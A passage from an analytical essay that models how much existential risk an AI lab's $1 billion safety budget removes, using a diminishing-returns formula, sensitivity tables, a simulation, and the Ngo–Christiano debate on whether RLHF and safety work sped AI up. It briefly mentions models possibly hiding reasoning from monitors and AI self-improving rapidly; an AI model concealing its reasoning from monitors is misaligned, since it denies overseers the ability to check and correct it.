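| $26.7 million | Median estimate of what technical safety research has cost | 37 |
| $3 billion | Roughly the most that humanity could pay | 0.33 |

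Only the middle price is an estimate of what safety work has achieved. The other two are funders' thresholds, so they give the risk reduction a lab would need to meet them. If the lab applied to Sempere for a $1 billion grant, it would have to reduce existential risk by a third of a basis point to avoid immediate rejection, and by 185 basis points to make him enthusiastic.

Even the middle price gives different results depending on whether one uses Sempere's median or his average. The median of $26.7 million per basis point implies 37 bp, while the average of 0.136 bp per $1 million implies 136 bp.

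These prices also cannot hold for large sums. At $5.4 million per basis point, $10 billion would remove 1,850 bp of risk, or 18.5 percentage points. That is more than Ord's estimate of one in six, or about 16.7 points, for all existential risk this century.

Sempere warns that his $5.4 million threshold assumes funders can't afford to remove all the risk and still have money left. He adds that his research price would need updating if, say, another billionaire paid for all the plausible technical safety research. A lab that spends $1 billion every year is close to meeting that condition.

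### An estimate from five inputs

A formula with diminishing returns avoids the problem, because it can never remove more risk than exists:

**basis points removed = R × [1 − (1 − d)^log₂(1 + g)] × c × t**

*R* is the baseline risk in basis points. Each doubling of the field's cumulative effort removes a fraction *d* of the remaining risk, as in the career calculator. The lab's budget increases that cumulative effort by a fraction *g*. *c* is the counterfactual share, and *t* is the share of the work that concerns catastrophic risk rather than problems such as rude or biased answers.

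| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, *R* | 100 bp | 1,000 bp | 3,000 bp |
| Reduction per doubling, *d* | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Budget as a share of past effort, *g* | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Counterfactual share, *c* | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Share on catastrophic risk, *t* | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| **Basis points removed** | **0.0028** | **4.1** | **243** |
| **Cost per basis point** | **$362 billion** | **$244 million** | **$4.1 million** |

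In the central case, the budget adds a quarter to the field's past effort, which is about a third of a doubling. At 5% per doubling, this lowers the risk by 1.64% of its starting level, or 16.4 bp out of 1,000. Half of that reduction would have happened anyway, which leaves 8.2 bp. Half of the work has nothing to do with catastrophe, which leaves 4.1 bp.

The result is about a ninth of the 37 bp that Sempere's median price implies, and the two 50% shares explain much of the difference. Without them, the budget would remove 16.4 bp at $61 million per bp.

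The formula also gives a more believable estimate for $10 billion. With the other central inputs unchanged, that budget reduces risk by 22 bp, at about $450 million per bp, so ten times the budget buys a little over five times the reduction.

The result could be worse than the low case. If safety research has no effect on catastrophic risk, *d* is zero and no amount of money buys a basis point of risk reduction.

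### Three traps in the formula

The value of *g* depends on whether the evaluator counts money or people. The career calculator put the field's past effort at about 15,000 researcher-years. At $100,000 each, those cost $1.5 billion, so another $1 billion adds 67%. But a researcher at a frontier lab might cost $1 million a year, including computing. The same budget then pays for 1,000 researcher-years, which adds less than 7%.

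The estimate is 9.3 bp if the evaluator counts money and 1.2 bp if they count people. The choice between them depends on whether a well-equipped lab researcher achieves ten times as much as someone who costs $100,000.

Multiplying *c* by *t* can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the lab spends half its budget on catastrophic risk, and 90% of that work would not have happened otherwise. It spends the other half on ordinary product safety, of which only 10% is additional. Across the whole budget, *c* and *t* are both 50%, as in the central case, so the formula gives 4.1 bp. But the product work doesn't reduce catastrophic risk, and 90% of the catastrophic-risk work is additional, so the correct answer is 7.4 bp. Evaluators can avoid this error by estimating *c* for the catastrophic-risk work alone.

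Finally, the formula counts the whole $1 billion as the cost. If customers would have made the lab do half of the work anyway, concern about safety added only $500 million to its spending, and the 4.1 bp cost $122 million each.

### Changing one input at a time

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how much the answer moves. Here, each row changes one input and keeps the other four at their central values:

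| Input | Result at the low value | Result at the high value | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, *R* | 0.41 bp ($2.4 billion each) | 12.3 bp ($81 million) | 30-fold |
| Reduction per doubling, *d* | 0.81 bp ($1.2 billion) | 8.3 bp ($120 million) | 10-fold |
| Counterfactual share, *c* | 0.82 bp ($1.2 billion) | 7.4 bp ($136 million) | 9-fold |
| Share of past effort, *g* | 1.8 bp ($569 million) | 12.5 bp ($80 million) | 7-fold |
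| Share on catastrophic risk, *t* | 1.6 bp ($611 million) | 7.4 bp ($136 million) | 4.5-fold |

No single change brings the cost below $80 million per basis point. Raising both *R* and *g* to their high values gives 37.5 bp at $26.7 million each, which happens to match Sempere's median.

Baseline risk, *R*, has the largest effect on the answer. The lab can ignore it when ranking projects that address the same risk, but needs it to compare its safety research with a pandemic programme or malaria nets.

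The order of the rows depends partly on the ranges in the first table, and a sensitivity analysis can't show whether those ranges are too narrow. If the range for *d* were 0.1% to 10%, for example, it would change the answer about 100-fold, more than any other input.

### When the errors come together

The high case removes about 88,000 times as much risk as the low case. That gap exaggerates the uncertainty if the inputs are independent, because all five are unlikely to be extreme at once. If each input has a one-in-20 chance of falling below its range, the chance that all five do is one in 3.2 million.

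A simulation can account for this. Suppose each input follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the low and high values mark the middle 90% of it. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, and if the errors are independent, an overestimate of one input often offsets an underestimate of another.

The natural logarithms of the five ranges are about 3.4, 2.3, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.5. If the inputs all rise and fall together, these widths simply add up to 11.4, which corresponds to the 88,000-fold gap. If the inputs are independent, the widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

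**√(3.4² + 2.3² + 2.2² + 2.0² + 1.5²) ≈ 5.3**

A width of 5.3 corresponds to a spread of about 200-fold. The budget then reduces existential risk by roughly 0.06 to 12 basis points, which works out to $16 billion per basis point at the low end of that range and $80 million at the high end.

Sempere notes that multiplying many wide distributions will often produce narrower ones. Here, the 200-fold spread is narrow only in comparison with the 88,000-fold gap. It is still much wider than the 30-fold range for baseline risk, because multiplying by another independent uncertain number always adds uncertainty.

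The central case is also fairly optimistic compared with the simulation, which has a median of about 0.9 bp, less than a quarter of the central case's 4.1 bp. The central case uses 1,000 bp from a range of 100 to 3,000 bp and 50% from a range of 10% to 90%, but the geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 550 bp and 30%. The simulation's mean is higher than its median, at about 3 bp, or roughly $320 million per basis point.

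All of these figures assume independence, which is hard to defend. Even a modest correlation between the inputs makes a big difference:

| Correlation between every pair of inputs | Spread of the middle 90% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 200-fold |
| 0.2 | about 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 | about 7,000-fold |
| 1 | about 88,000-fold |

Some inputs probably rise together. Work on catastrophic risk is often hard to sell, so a lab that does a lot of it may have both a high *t* and a high *c*.

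An evaluator's biases can have the same effect. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that it is easy to rationalise why a line of research matters, because the future could go so many ways. He saw "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals" inside AI companies in particular. A safety team that wants to believe in its work may overestimate *d*, *c* and *t* together, so the errors won't cancel.

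*R* and *d* probably move in opposite directions, since both depend on how hard alignment is. In the extreme case, where *R* is always high when *d* is low, the spread shrinks from 200-fold to about 30-fold, and the mean falls by about half, to 1.5 bp. Treating the two inputs as independent would therefore overstate both the spread and the mean.

### What an audit could settle

Auditors with access to the lab's records could narrow three of the five inputs:

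| Input | What auditors could check | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Share on catastrophic risk, *t* | Project descriptions, staff time and computing logs | Which projects should count |
| Counterfactual share, *c* | Planning documents and requests from customers | What this lab and its rivals would have done |
| Share of past effort, *g* | The lab's own spending | The amount and quality of everyone else's work |
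| Reduction per doubling, *d* | Nothing at present | Everything |
| Baseline risk, *R* | Nothing at present | Everything |

A perfect audit, one that removed all doubt about *t*, *c* and *g*, would narrow the spread from 200-fold to about 60-fold. That is still wide enough for readers to disagree about whether the lab's safety work is a bargain or a waste of money.

Outsiders are far from having such an audit. According to *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed neither their safety spending nor a full breakdown of their costs, and outsiders had only approximate counts of their safety researchers. Most of that information dates from 2025, before Anthropic published its computing share.

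That page belongs to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference project that has also tried to model Anthropic's overall impact. The attempt shows what a fuller estimate might include, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic has achieved. The wiki's spending figures also conflict. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* puts annual safety spending at $400–700 million for Anthropic, $300–600 million for Google DeepMind and $200–400 million for OpenAI, a total of $0.9–1.7 billion. Another page on the wiki puts worldwide spending at only $0.5–1 billion.

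The size of the budget has little effect on the cost per basis point, because a larger budget also removes more risk. With the other inputs at their central values, and past effort still worth $4 billion, a $400 million budget removes 1.8 bp at $228 million per bp, and a $700 million budget removes 3.0 bp at $236 million per bp. An auditor who established the exact budget would learn a lot about how much risk the lab removed but very little about the cost per basis point. The auditor would learn much more about that cost from the shares *c* and *t*.

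An evaluator can estimate *R* and *d* only by asking people what they think. Sempere suggests a Delphi process, in which participants write down their estimates and reasons, read one another's reasons, and then revise their estimates. This would stop one person's guess from determining the result, though the result would still measure only what the participants believe.

### If the work also raises risk

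None of the inputs so far includes harm from the spending. If the same $1 billion also raises existential risk by more than 4.1 bp, the central result turns negative.

Safety research can raise risk by making AI more useful. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the extreme example of household robots that kill babies while cleaning. A company would have to solve this problem before it could sell any robots. If the solution also lets the company deploy more powerful systems that only look safe, the research may make a catastrophe more likely.

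The best-known real case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose release drew many billions of dollars into AI.

Ngo thinks that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a lot to speed up AI development in this way. He points out that OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times its size trained to imitate good answers. Beth Barnes replied that the small model had probably overfitted to the raters' tastes. Ngo objects that people who set out to make AI safer ended up doing something so close to ordinary capability research, though he doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad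 for the world.

Christiano defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers need to try simple methods before they can study how those methods fail, and that imitation would have worked nearly as well commercially. In a footnote he added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

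In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought this was far too high until he learned that Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year. The $10 billion was then an increase of 2–5%, which seemed plausible to him. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

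How much risk does a week add? Nobody knows, but a break-even point is easy to calculate. Suppose that bringing powerful AI forward by a year adds 100 bp, a tenth of the central baseline, and that shorter periods add risk in proportion:

| How much sooner powerful AI arrives | Risk added | Net effect of the $1 billion | Cost per basis point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 4.1 bp removed | $244 million |
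| 3 days | 0.8 bp | 3.3 bp removed | $306 million |
| 1 week | 1.9 bp | 2.2 bp removed | $460 million |
| 2 weeks | 3.8 bp | 0.3 bp removed | $3.9 billion |
| 4 weeks | 7.7 bp | 3.6 bp added | None: risk rises |

The budget breaks even at about 15 days, which is within the range that Christiano gave for ChatGPT. Time may be worth more than this. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a one-year pause removes nearly half of the risk, which would lower the break-even point to about three days. But a pause just before AI takes over most research is probably worth more than the same delay several years earlier. The guesses about RLHF also concern a new technique in a much smaller industry, so we can't use them to estimate how much another $1 billion of safety research would speed up AI today.

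Near the break-even point, the cost per basis point is almost useless as a measure. An extra week of acceleration raises it from $460 million to $3.9 billion, although the net effect changes by only 1.9 bp. Past that point, dividing cost by effect gives a negative number, which gets closer to zero the more harm a project does. An evaluator who isn't sure whether a project helps should report the net effect in basis points instead.

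### Is faster progress always worse?

Christiano thinks that slowing AI by avoiding useful safety work would achieve little. If companies don't realise how capable their models are, they may invest slowly and then rush ahead when they find out. He prefers gradual progress, and expects most of the valuable safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous. If he is right, simply counting lost time overstates the risk added by a week of acceleration now.

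Ngo replies that people have used this argument to justify speeding up almost every part of AI development, from algorithms to investment, each time assuming that something else will limit progress later. The most plausible limit was the supply of chips, but Ngo notes that many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. In that case, a chip shortage wouldn't stop the rapid progress that earlier work had brought closer.

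They also disagree about the counterfactual. A commenter told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that one has to compare the harm with the benefits. I think he is right, but an evaluator has to apply the counterfactual share to both sides. It would be cheating to credit the lab with the full benefit because nobody else would have done the work, and then excuse the harm because somebody else would have. If the lab's research removes 8.2 bp and adds 10 bp before the adjustment, a share of 50% reduces these to 4.1 and 5 bp, so the net harm falls from 1.8 to 0.9 bp.

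The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI in tasks that people find hard to check, replied to Ngo in the comments on *What just happened?*. He accepted that progress in alignment almost inevitably speeds up commercialisation. But he didn't think this settled whether the research had made things worse, because today's models could have been much more dangerous. For example, they might not have written out their reasoning in words that people can monitor, or they might have been useless for safety research. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck. Another commenter wanted someone to estimate the harm from faster AI development in numbers "instead of just vibes".

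The answer may also depend on what the lab studies. In a companion post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo lists building automated alignment researchers among the strategies that seem likely to repeat past mistakes. An AI agent that can run alignment experiments can probably run capability experiments too. A lab that spends much of its $1 billion on such agents might get both a higher *d* and a larger acceleration, so a more successful programme wouldn't necessarily have a better net effect.

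### Sempere's doubt about the whole field

Sempere isn't sure that the AI safety community has reduced risk at all. By warning that AI could become extremely powerful, it may have attracted people who wanted that power for themselves. He adds that the success of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic drew in less scrupulous imitators. But his benchmark counts only the positive effect of technical research, because he considers such research relatively harmless. His price of $26.7 million per basis point, and the 37 bp it implies for the lab's $1 billion, therefore leave out the kind of harm that Ngo describes.

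He offers funders three ways to respond. They could pay only for work that seems very unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. He admits that even this might draw attention to how powerful AI could become. They could also accept that some grants will backfire and lower their estimates accordingly. Or they could decide that the damage is already done, since everyone now knows about AI and more safety research won't attract much more attention.

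The last response is more convincing for a charity than for a lab. Investors are already spending heavily on AI, so another paper on its risks is unlikely to alert them to it. But a lab can still use its safety research to release a better product sooner.

To be consistent, critics who blame the safety movement for helping to create the leading labs should also give it some credit for the people who now work on AI risk and for public awareness of it. Those benefits may be larger or smaller than the harm, and they are at least as hard to measure.

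Suppose the lab's research adds exactly 1 bp of existential risk, and its benefit follows the simulation with independent inputs. The median benefit is about 0.9 bp, so the research is slightly more likely to raise risk than to lower it. But the mean benefit is about 3 bp, so the budget still lowers risk by about 2 bp on average. A risk-neutral funder would approve it, while the backfire-averse donors in Duffy's simulation might well refuse.
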